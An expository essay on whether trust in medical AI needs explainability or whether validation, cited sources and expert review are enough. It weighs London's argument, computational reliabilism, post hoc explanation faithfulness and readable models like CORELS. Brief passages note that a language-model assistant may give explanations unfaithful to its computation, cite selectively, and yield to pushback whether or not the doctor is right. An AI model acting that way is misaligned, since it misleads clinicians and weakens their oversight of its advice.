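# Whether trust in AI decisions requires explainability, or whether cited sources and expert checks are enough

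## What each side is asking for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into methods that help people understand why an AI system produced a given output. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates its rise as an organised field to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a funding programme with users' trust as its central aim. Many researchers now dispute the programme's underlying assumption that people have to understand a system's outputs before they can properly rely on them. Some critics reply that good test results are enough. Others would accept an answer that cites sources and passes an expert's check. Much of the argument concerns medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone and where doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands.

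Consider a hospital doctor whose patient has an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys. The hospital provides an AI assistant built on a large language model, a neural network that engineers have trained on text to produce more text. The doctor enters the patient's record. The assistant recommends one blood thinner over another, cites two journal papers and prints a paragraph of reasoning: the kidneys clear the other drug from the body, these kidneys work badly, so that drug could build up to a dangerous level. Before prescribing, the doctor could ask several things:

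- Why did the model produce this recommendation and not the other drug?
- Do the two papers support the recommendation?
- Would a specialist who looked at this patient's record agree?
- How often are the assistant's recommendations right for patients like this one?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The papers may support the drug even though the model would have named it without them. A specialist may agree with the model for reasons that played no part in its computation. An assistant that is right 95 times in 100 may still be wrong about this patient. People who argue over trust in AI mostly disagree about which of these questions the doctor needs answered.

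### How a neural network comes to be a black box

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Software turns the input into a list of numbers, and each layer of the network turns that list into a new one by a rule of roughly this form:

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the input list, $W$ is a table of weights that multiply it, $b$ is a list of constants, and $\sigma$ is a fixed simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $h$ goes into the next layer. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts them at random values, measures the network's error on examples, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model ends up with billions of weights, none of which is a written rule about kidneys or blood thinners.

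An engineer who has an AI system's weights can look up every multiplication it performs. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that this access doesn't amount to an explanation, because there are too many operations for anyone to survey and they are "sub-symbolic", which makes any single calculation hard to interpret. People therefore know in general terms what the system does but can't tell why it gave one output rather than another. They also can't easily foresee its mistakes. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Such errors generally come to light only through extensive testing.

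A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Some systems are black boxes because their developers keep the workings a trade secret, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI*. Opacity also depends on who is looking, and Afroogh and colleagues distinguish between what is opaque to developers, to scientists in the field of application and to lay users. An engineer might trace a computation without knowing whether it makes medical sense, and a blood specialist might have the opposite problem.

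### Interpretability, explanation and trust

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model computes its outputs. A risk score that adds points for age, weight and blood pressure is highly interpretable because anyone can redo the sum. Interpretability doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as the scoring sheets clinicians already use. Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models in principle, but warn that they are difficult to build for text and images, and that for some tasks an equally good one may not exist.

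A post hoc explanation accounts for an output after the model has produced it, and can come from a separate method or from the model itself. The usual medical example is a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the output. Another example is the paragraph of reasoning that the hospital assistant attaches to its recommendation.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. The assistant's paragraph gives the kidneys as the reason. If the assistant would have recommended the same drug without the kidney results in the record, that suggests the paragraph is unfaithful, although its medical point could still be correct. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a post hoc account of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a second model that matched the first completely would make the first readable and leave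 nothing to explain. This seems to confuse faithfulness with completeness, which their own glossary lists as a separate property. An account can leave out a great deal and still be right about what it includes.

Felt trust is a feeling of confidence, which may come from familiarity or a fluent manner as easily as from evidence. Justified reliance means acting on an output with good grounds to think it correct. A doctor can be at ease with an assistant that nobody has tested, or uneasy with one that has an excellent record. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, adds a distinction from philosophy between trusting someone, which presupposes that they have the right motives, and merely counting on something to work. An opaque AI has no motives of the right kind, so a clinician can only count on it to work. On Holm's account, then, most talk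 of trust in medical AI is about whether a clinician is justified in acting on the system's output.

"Justified" is also ambiguous. Buijsman separates grounds for believing an output from grounds for using a system at all in settings where mistakes have serious consequences. The difference shows in Babic and colleagues' example of a model that estimates when a patient will die. A doctor could have every reason to believe the estimate, and a full explanation of it, and still not know whether to tell the patient.

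### The Explanation View and the Validation View

Holm describes two main positions. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a black-box output in a medical decision only if she is offered a post hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced that output. On the Validation View, she is justified in using the output if the device has been validated to the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices.

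The Explanation View holds that an explanation is necessary for trust in an AI system to be justified, but not sufficient, since a system can be easy to explain and bad at its job. The Validation View holds that passing the tests is sufficient, though something else might be too, such as a specialist checking the individual recommendation.

On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a device's output only if she is offered an explanation. On the Validation View, she is justified whenever the device has passed validation. Anyone who holds both views must also accept that every validated device offers an explanation. A hospital assistant that has passed all the trials one could wish for, but prints only the name of a drug, would be a counterexample. The doctor may use its recommendation under the Validation View but not under the Explanation View, so at most one of the views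 can be true as a general principle. Both could be false, since validation might be insufficient in some cases and something other than an explanation might make up the difference.

The Explanation View requires an explanation that enables the clinician to understand why the system produced a given output. A plausible paragraph that names the wrong cause cannot do that. A heat map that did would be enough, even if the network underneath stayed a black box, because the view doesn't require an interpretable model. Holm leaves the level of detail to the purposes of the audience, and notes that people who ask "why" usually want to know why they got this output rather than another. For the doctor, this means why the system recommended this blood thinner and not the other, which is a much smaller question than how the network works. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI‑supported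 medical decision‑making*, likewise defines the explanations that medicine needs as practical and non-exhaustive, and wants them alongside thorough validation in real clinics.

Few people in the debate hold either view without qualification. Holm argues that explanations are needed where doctor and patient decide together, but allows that validated accuracy alone may sometimes be enough elsewhere. Cinà and colleagues, who argue for explainable AI (XAI), call the choice between explanation and evaluation a false dichotomy. They hold that thorough evaluation should be the default, and that whether an explanation is also needed depends on the application. Buijsman requires an explanation of the decision rather than of the model's output. On this view, a doctor may use an opaque system if she can explain her prescription by the patient's kidney function and the published evidence, without mentioning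 the model.

### Citations and expert checks

Some people would accept the assistant because the papers it cites check out and specialists approve of its answers. They want reasons to believe an answer and are fairly indifferent to what caused it.

Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They draw a comparison with an American appeals judge, who examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the trial judge made legal errors, but does not try to find out what really swayed the trial judge, who may have old sympathies with the police. The doctor can likewise ask whether the two cited papers are good grounds for the drug, whatever went on in the network. This extends the comparison beyond its original purpose, since Babic and colleagues are mainly concerned with ethical justification,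 such as whether an algorithm's ordering of a kidney queue is morally acceptable. The analogy is also imperfect because an appeals court normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them, while the doctor must check whether the papers exist and support the claim.

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) also holds that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for the use of an AI system to be justified. It cites two conditions under which an explanation could support trust: the explanation is faithful enough for the user to understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning matches what the user already regards as acceptable. The second condition depends on the user's own knowledge of the subject, so even those who favour explanation end up relying on an expert's judgement.

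The two demands overlap somewhat in practice, because an explanation can help someone check an answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps a person taking advice from an AI only so far as it lets her verify that the answer is correct. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates two properties that researchers have measured. Simulatability is whether an explanation helps users predict what the model will do, for instance when the input changes. Verifiability is whether a justification helps users judge if the answer is right. The doctor writing a prescription needs verifiability, while an engineer looking for a fault in the assistant may care more about simulatability.

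How much XAI helps someone check answers is disputed. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) quotes the philosopher Koskinen, who says XAI analyses give researchers no "justificatory reasons", meaning nothing they could use to evaluate whether a result is valid. Peters replies that common post hoc methods do give developers and researchers ways to check a classifier's decisions.

"Expert validation" also needs splitting, because it refers to two different activities. A specialist may review a single answer by reading the patient's record and saying whether she would prescribe the same drug. This gives direct evidence about that case, but it takes a specialist's time for every answer, and a hospital with enough specialists to do this would have less need of the assistant. Or specialists may test the whole system by marking its answers to many cases. If they found 940 of 1,000 recommendations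 sound, the doctor would know that about six in a hundred are wrong on cases like those in the test, but not whether today's recommendation is wrong.

A good score from expert markers doesn't automatically satisfy the Validation View either. The advocates Holm quotes want rigorous validation across many diverse populations, with evidence that patients' outcomes improve. Specialists could approve an assistant's answers to a thousand written cases without anyone having measured whether patients did better.

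### What a review of the medical debate found

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews the arguments about whether clinical AI must be explainable. On 1 May 2024, Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases covering medicine, technology and philosophy, with no limit on publication date. They kept peer-reviewed works in English that gave premises for their claims on this question, and excluded those that only named an advantage of explainable AI. This left 34 publications from 25 journals over six years. They coded the texts line by line, grouped the arguments into themes, marked each publication as for or against the necessity of explainability, and kept a running tally of the two positions over time.

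The tally showed no consensus and no trend. Nine themes of argument came out of the coding:

| Theme | Those who require explainability stress | Those who do not stress |
|---|---|---|
| Priority in knowledge | theoretical transparency | results of empirical tests |
| Performance | generalising to new settings, less bias | accuracy and efficiency |
| Autonomy and informed consent | understanding the mechanism | understanding benefits and harms |
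| Justice | being able to criticise the reasoning | being able to criticise the process |
| Trust | transparency about the output | transparency about development |
| Due diligence and liability | the quality of the decision process | the value of the result |
| Statute | a legal right to explanation | explanation as good practice only |
| Achievability | simplified explanations suffice | real systems are too complex |
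| Scientific discovery | possible new knowledge | the risk of false mechanisms |

Alex John London and Luciano Floridi stood out as representatives of the two sides. London puts accuracy ahead of explainability, and Floridi would add explicability to the four classic principles of medical ethics.

The tally deserves some caution because it counts publications without assessing the quality of their arguments. The reviewers' definition of explainability also includes both transparent reasoning and post hoc analysis, so an author who wants readable models can be grouped with one who would accept a heat map. Blackman and Veerapen are not neutral, either. They conclude that the arguments so far fail to show that explainability is necessary for clinical AI in general, though they find the case against black boxes that decide on their own compelling. They complain that many defenders of explainability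 write as if using a black box meant letting it decide alone, when in most proposed uses the doctor can also rely on the patient, the test results and her own training.

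## Whether a reliable system needs to give reasons

The case against requiring explanations usually starts with an argument London published in 2019, mostly about medicine. London grants that people have good reason to want explanations from experts. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a thicker beam, which lets outsiders judge her decision and hold her accountable for it. She can do this because engineers know the causes at work in a bridge fairly completely. London argues that doctors seldom have such complete knowledge of the causes they deal with.

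### London's argument

1. Medical theory is often incomplete or wrong. Researchers frequently don't know how a disease arises or how a treatment acts on it. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large late-stage trials, fail there.
2. Doctors can treat people well without knowing a mechanism. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its workings are still uncertain.
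3. A plausible theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that taking as much tissue as possible from the breast would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people also expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease, until researchers had to stop a trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer got more cancer, and died more often, on the supplements than without them.
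4. Doctors' own judgements are partly opaque. When a patient differs from the people in the trials, a doctor adjusts for age or other illnesses, and it may be unclear what information she drew on or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree.
5. Less accurate tools hurt patients. They miss disease in some people and send others for needless tests, so anyone who picks such a tool because it is easier to understand needs to show a benefit that makes up for the harm.

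London concludes that where people know little about the underlying causes, careful testing should take priority over explanation. He argues that hospitals should use a system only for tasks it has been tested on, and that developers should run trials that compare it with ordinary care and measure how patients fare. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, later applied the same phrase to a blanket preference for accuracy.

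The drug examples conflate two kinds of ignorance. A doctor may know exactly why she prescribed lithium to a patient without knowing how it acts on the brain. An author whom Blackman and Veerapen quote makes this objection. The doctor knows which facts about the patient she weighed, and she would hesitate to prescribe a drug if its trials had included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. With a black box, she doesn't know which facts affected the output. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can still compare her patient with the people in the model's training data.

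Knowing what data a model was trained on helps a doctor less than it seems to. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes training opacity, which means that nobody can in practice predict the finished model from the data, because learning algorithms are so sensitive to small changes in the data, even in the order of the examples. A model could have trained on plenty of patients like the one she is treating and still do badly on them. The doctor needs the model's test score on such patients, which a hospital can give her without knowing how the model works inside.

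London's conclusion also applies only where causal knowledge is thin. Doctors understand well that failing kidneys clear some drugs slowly, so the doctor choosing a blood thinner can check a recommendation against a sound theory. She would find it harder to check a system that detected heart disease in a photograph of the eye through a pattern no specialist recognised. Explaining the model wouldn't supply the missing theory because, as *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes, explaining a prediction doesn't by itself establish a biological mechanism. London thinks that a readable model can even mislead people into treating its correlations as causes. Someone might make that mistake with a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, when intensive treatment had kept them alive.

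The argument from lost accuracy assumes that there is accuracy to lose. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes this for data with naturally meaningful entries, which are common in medicine. She argues that readable models can come out ahead, because people who understand a result can process the data better next time. Blackman and Veerapen make a mathematical point against this. Let $M$ be all the models that could do a task, and $E$ the subset of them that people can understand. Then

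$$\max_{m \in E} \text{accuracy}(m) \;\le\; \max_{m \in M} \text{accuracy}(m)$$

The best possible readable model can match the best possible model of any kind but never beat it. This doesn't help a hospital much in deciding which model to buy, because the two may perform equally well and the hospital has to choose among existing models, which may not be the best possible ones.

### Computational reliabilism

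London says less about what besides test results could show that a system is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offered an answer for computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. It is a form of process reliabilism, a theory in philosophy on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Someone who reads the time off a good clock has a justified belief about the time even if she has no idea what is inside the clock. Durán and Formanek discuss four grounds for calling a computer process reliable:

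- verification and validation, in which developers check that the program computes what they meant it to compute and that its results match observations
- robustness analysis, in which they vary the assumptions and see whether the results hold
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the knowledge of experts who judge the design and the results

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the view to medicine. A doctor who followed it would ask who tested the hospital assistant and on which patients, how earlier versions performed, and what specialists thought of it, all of which can be answered without examining how the assistant works internally.

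They also argue that transparency tools can't establish how a black box works. Suppose a hospital has a black box $A$ that classifies skin cancers, and buys a second program $P$ that lists how the size, shape and colour of a mole lead to $A$'s output. A doctor who reads the list comes to believe that she understands $A$, but she is right only if $P$ describes $A$ correctly. $P$ may itself be a black box that leaves out variables or groups them misleadingly. If a third program were added to explain $P$, the doctor would then need to know whether that program was correct.

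The regress arises only if every program must be transparent to be trusted, which computational reliabilists deny. If outside evidence can show that $A$ is reliable, it could show the same of $P$. For example, a tester could change the colour of the mole and check whether $A$ reacts as $P$ predicts. So Durán and Jongsma's argument is a good one against offering an explanation in place of testing, but not against explanations that have passed their own tests.

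*Beyond transparency* (2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, and whose makers used varied "reliability indicators" of this sort to specify, code and maintain it. But a program can be right most of the time and still do badly on one group of patients. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 99 times in 100 and never finds a case. Suppose the hospital assistant gets 950 of 1,000 recommendations right, but only 70 of the 100 for patients with failing kidneys. It is right for almost 98% of the other patients, but if the doctor's patient today has failing kidneys, the overall figure of 95% badly overstates how far the doctor can rely on it.

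*From understanding to justifying* applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence and accepts occasional errors, and even low predictive accuracy, as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. But an individual patient or defendant also needs the algorithm's record on cases like hers, and someone has to decide which features make a case similar.

Durán and Jongsma hold that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor in acting. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) agree in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, noting that a trustworthy diagnosis of cancer doesn't by itself justify chemotherapy. They also point out an ambiguity in Durán and Jongsma's paper, which presents reliability without transparency as enough for believing a result but elsewhere calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *Response to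 our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that other commentators had similar doubts about reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

### Whether test results carry over to the next hospital

A drug that lowers blood pressure in one hospital will probably lower it in the next. An author in Blackman and Veerapen's review argues that we can't expect the same consistency from models because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a system and those it handles in use. Moving a system to another hospital in the same city can cause such a shift.

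*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) gives the example of Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. Developers had trained it on sharp, well-lit, centred images, and it was about 90% accurate. In clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre. The system often couldn't read them, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

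Blackman and Veerapen reply that poor generalisation is a fault of the algorithm and its data, that people can detect it if developers are open about how they built the system, and that even a wrong answer can come with a rational-looking explanation. The retinopathy case mostly supports their view. Explaining the outputs would not have improved the photographs, but a trial in an ordinary clinic would have exposed the problem. Drug trials aren't a perfect standard either. Cinà and colleagues point to a large literature on trials whose participants don't represent ordinary patients, or whose results soon go out of date.

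Change over time is harder to catch by testing. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. Even an algorithm that stays the same can become inaccurate when the world changes. They imagine a model that rightly counts a patient's postcode as a warning sign because a toxic factory stands nearby. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model still counts the postcode, so it overestimates how serious cancers are among people who live there. Some have unnecessary surgery, and nobody notices the mistake because their tumours would never have harmed them.

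Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal this. But a doctor who saw the postcode among the reasons and knew that the factory had closed might discount the diagnosis the same day. So a faithful explanation could help people catch some errors sooner than retesting would.

### Whether accurate answers make patients healthier

Hatherley and colleagues object that accuracy alone doesn't make patients better. A doctor may ignore an AI's diagnosis or misread a probability, and the decisions of insurers and courts also affect what happens next. Writing in 2023, they saw a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI had improved patients' health. Accuracy also isn't always doctors' top priority. In one study Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted the AI to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas for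 them to examine.

Opacity may widen the gap between accuracy and benefit. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting a system's advice even after seeing it perform well, which is more common among experts and when a system seems opaque. Some invented numbers show how a less accurate system could then do more good. Suppose doctors on their own choose the right drug for 80 patients in 100. An opaque system is right for 95, but doctors follow it only half the time. A readable one is right for 92, and they follow it nine times in ten. If their willingness to follow advice has nothing to do with whether the advice is right, the number of patients who get the right drug is

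$$\text{opaque: } 0.5 \times 95 + 0.5 \times 80 = 87.5$$

$$\text{readable: } 0.9 \times 92 + 0.1 \times 80 = 90.8$$

The readable system gets the right drug to about three more patients in every hundred.

Different numbers would reverse the result, and a hospital might also persuade its doctors to follow the opaque system more often. London doesn't rest his case on accuracy scores, either. He asks for trials that compare a system with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients, and the results would already reflect any doctors ignoring the system. The objection is therefore a reason not to buy a system on its accuracy figures, and a reason for supporters of the Validation View to test system and doctor together, but it doesn't show that explanations are necessary.

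### Decisions that doctor and patient share

Holm's case for explanation rests on shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient weigh the options together using the same information. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque AI ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the expected side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system has proved very accurate, but not why this treatment is more likely to have good results than the alternatives. Holm thinks the two of them can't properly deliberate without that explanation.

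Blackman and Veerapen answer that informed consent doesn't require knowledge of a mechanism. Doctors treat diseases with no known cause, and no one in the literature worries about whether those patients can consent. They add that a doctor who has relevant knowledge besides the AI's recommendation can use it to explain her reasoning to the patient, while a doctor who has none couldn't assess the AI's explanation anyway.

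This overlooks a common intermediate case, in which a doctor might never have thought of a treatment herself but could judge the reasons for it once she saw them, much as people can check a crossword they couldn't have solved. An explanation would give her reasons to assess and pass on.

It would have to be the right sort of explanation, though. The patient probably wants to know how many women in her position survive after each operation, how often the cancer returns and what recovery is like. A heat map of her scan would show none of this. In Hatherley and colleagues' terms, she mainly needs a justification of the treatment rather than an explanation of the output, and the doctor could base one on published trials without knowing anything about the network.

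The doctor couldn't learn from the trials whether a treatment recommendation contains value judgements. Véliz and colleagues point out that it may, for instance about tolerating pain, living longer or keeping one's body intact. If the system ranks operations by survival alone, the ranking doesn't reflect the priorities of a patient who would accept some extra risk to keep her breasts. The doctor then needs to know how the ranking came about, but she may not need an explanation of the single output if the developers say what they trained the system to maximise. There may be no such statement for a large language model, because its priorities emerge from training and nobody wrote them all down.

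### Answering for the evidence

Holm also argues that doctors are responsible for the evidence they use. They select it, fit it to the patient and present it, so they have to understand it well enough to defend it. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, make a similar argument against London. They argue that, unlike a pill, a model that makes decisions stands in for a doctor, and that the methods for appraising pills don't establish who is accountable when the model fails.

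Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that did well in tests but mistakes one patient's COVID-19 for a cold, so the patient goes home without the ventilator they needed. A doctor who could follow the model's faulty reasoning and acted on it anyway seems more to blame than one who couldn't follow it. They conclude that interpretability matters to accountability.

If doctors bear less blame for tools they can't understand, some may prefer such tools. The example also assumes that a doctor who can read a tool's reasoning will notice the errors in it. Blackman and Veerapen doubt this, citing findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones.

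Yoon and colleagues describe a 2018 case in which a doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that a computer program had recommended. The drugs were unsafe for the patient, and she died. A medical expert blamed the doctor for not using his own judgement before acting on the program's recommendation. The court decided that the expert knew too little about programming and found for the doctor and the software company, but an appeal later succeeded.

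How much would a doctor have to understand to answer for her use of an AI? Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs and point instead to radiography machines. Only specialists may operate these, because the operator has to know how the machine can go wrong. That knowledge is general, in that a radiographer knows movement blurs an image but doesn't trace how the machine produced each one.

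Theunissen and Browning ask for something similar, which they call an institutional explanation. It gives doctors reasons to rely on a system in their own setting by describing how its designers worked with doctors, how they measured its accuracy, which values guided the design and who monitors it in use. For a program that detects melanoma, it would include the fact that the developers trained it mainly on images of light skin, so it is probably less reliable on darker skin. This would help the doctor defend using the assistant at all, but it would help her less if the patient's family asked why the assistant had named this particular drug.

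A track record is least helpful when the system contradicts the doctor. Suppose she picks the better of two blood thinners 85% of the time and the assistant does so 95% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$P(\text{assistant right, doctor wrong}) = 0.95 \times 0.15 = 0.1425$$

$$P(\text{doctor right, assistant wrong}) = 0.85 \times 0.05 = 0.0425$$

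The assistant is therefore right in about 77% of their disagreements. If the doctor knew nothing else, she should follow it, though she would then be wrong in nearly one disagreement out of four. She can't identify those errors from the accuracy figures, but she sometimes could from the assistant's reasons, for instance if they showed that it hadn't accounted for a drug the patient already takes.

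### The comparison with human experts

Defenders of black-box AI often reply that doctors are black boxes too. London describes clinical judgement as coming from a neural network in the doctor's head that other people can't inspect. Zerilli and co-authors, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. If a hospital accepts a senior consultant's hunch, it seems unfair to demand more explanation from software with a better record.

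Developers could vouch for a model in roughly the way doctors vouch for themselves. According to Theunissen and Browning, a dermatologist defending her own reliability would say that she learned from pictures under a supervisor, that she is most comfortable with certain conditions on certain types of skin, and that she makes mistakes but is right much more often than not. Patients trust surgeons because of their years of training, their certification and oversight by other doctors, not because of what the consent form says.

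But a doctor can also question a colleague, and only some questions require the colleague to examine her own mind. "Why did you think of this drug?" does, and it invites the kind of answer that Zerilli and co-authors distrust. The colleague can answer "Did you see yesterday's kidney results?" or "What if the patient also takes aspirin?" well even if she is wrong about where her hunch came from. Such a question may bring up a fact she missed, and she may change her advice on the spot. If she is bluffing, she may run out of detail. She also knows that she might have to defend her advice later.

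A large language model also answers follow-up questions, and some of its answers can serve the same purpose. If the doctor mentions the aspirin and the assistant changes its recommendation and gives a reason, she can check that reason against what she knows, regardless of how the assistant produced it. But if she asks why the assistant chose the first drug, it generates new text, which may not accurately describe the computation behind the earlier answer.

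The exchange is also less useful than one with a colleague in other ways. An assistant can write fluently even when it is wrong, so the doctor can't rely on hesitation as a warning. It may give in when she pushes back, whether or not she is right, and it has no medical licence to lose. Its accuracy record may also come from tests of only its first answers. If specialists approved 950 of 1,000 first answers, the doctor still doesn't know how often the assistant is right after ten minutes of argument.

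The hospital can also delete the kidney results from the record, start a fresh conversation with the model and see whether the recommendation changes. It can repeat this many times, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. The same test wouldn't work on a colleague, who would remember the first version of the record. The test gives evidence about what produced the model's output without requiring anyone to interpret the network's weights.

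### What citations and checkable reasoning add

An assistant that cites sources and sets out its reasoning gives the doctor much of what these objections require. In the breast-surgery case, a cited trial could supply the survival figures for each operation, and the patient could weigh them against what she cares about. The doctor could use the trial to defend the decision. If the assistant contradicted her, she could examine its argument as well as its conclusion. She could also look up whether the trial had excluded patients like hers, which would reveal one kind of mismatch. All of this assumes that the papers exist and support the claims they are cited for.

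A doctor who checks an AI assistant's citations still doesn't learn what caused its output. For a single patient this may not matter, as long as the reasons given are sound and nothing important is missing. But the doctor sees only the papers that the assistant cited. If it cites two genuine papers in favour of one drug, she could miss ten trials that favour the other.

The cause of a recommendation matters more to the hospital, because the same process will produce future recommendations. A model that tends to name the most talked-about drug will do well until a less famous one is the right choice. Doctors who check each rationale separately could approve a long run of good answers without noticing this tendency.

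Citations also work best where medicine already has evidence that people can put into words. London's argument is strongest where no such evidence exists, as when a system detects disease in an image from a pattern nobody recognises. A paper could report how accurate that system is, but no paper would explain why a particular image shows disease. The assistant that cites sources can therefore offer reasons mostly where doctors could have found some themselves, and it adds little where the only evidence is a system's accuracy in tests.

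### Validation and loss of control

*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) extends the case for validation from medicine to regulation in general. It argues that regulators have focused too much on explanation and should make validation a central requirement. It sorts systems by whether they are valid, meaning reliable and consistent, and whether they are explainable. For explainable systems that haven't been fully validated, it recommends a regulatory sandbox, where developers can test them under lighter rules. Systems that are neither valid nor explainable would need audits before release, and some would be banned.

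Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel's argument matters most for systems that are valid but opaque, such as many deep-learning models. Explaining these can be expensive, delay their release or make them less accurate, so they would rely on testing before and after release, independent auditors and liability for harm. They also say that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and that developers should invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. This concession leaves much of the dispute open, because they give no figures for the costs or the benefits, and people who want explanations tend to think the benefits are large.

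Cinà and colleagues count human control among those benefits, and hold that rigorous clinical validation can't prevent its loss. They support trials, but worry that when hospitals adopt a technology quickly and on a large scale, doctors who can't engage with its reasons may end up merely carrying out whatever has proved effective, and lose skills. If an explanation shows a doctor that the system treated a worrying lab result as harmless, she can distrust that prediction and report it, which may expose a fault that affects many patients. Explanations could also reduce the need for trials on people, because developers could discard a clinically implausible model before testing it on anyone.

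A system could pass every trial and still leave doctors unable to notice when conditions had changed, or to manage without it, so this part of the disagreement isn't about error rates. It is less clear that explanations are the remedy, because a hospital can also keep control by auditing outcomes, being ready to switch the system off and having doctors decide some cases alone. Explanations add to this only if they are faithful and doctors read them critically. Véliz and colleagues wonder whether transparency would give some protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but they offer no evidence that it would. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation could make things worse by making a doctor feel in control of a decision she had only approved.

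## What explanation methods show and how faithful they are

An explanation can help a doctor catch an AI system's mistakes only if it is faithful. Faithfulness is hard to test, because nobody has a correct account of a black box to compare the explanation with. Researchers usually change something and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The hospital, for example, could delete the kidney results. A model simple enough to read needs no such test, because it serves as its own explanation.

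### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use readable models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on people in Broward County, Florida. This is the whole model:

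1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, Rudin reports, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

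A 22-year-old with two prior offences can see that rule 2 applies to him, and that with one offence fewer he would have got the opposite prediction. A judge can see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know it. The list also leaves less room for clerical errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a person's record is

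$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

None of this makes the list fair. A 19-year-old man with no prior offences can fully understand rule 1 and still have good reason to object to it.

CORELS keeps its lists short by putting a price on every rule. It searches for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where $\text{error}(f)$ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong and $\text{size}(f)$ is the number of rules. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Searches of this kind can take an impossibly long time, although CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

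Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She points out that when DARPA announced its explainable AI programme, it illustrated the trade-off with a chart that had no numbers on its axes and no data behind it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed faults in the data that they could correct. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest for black-box models with explanations attached. Interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes on the contest's data, and one won a prize.

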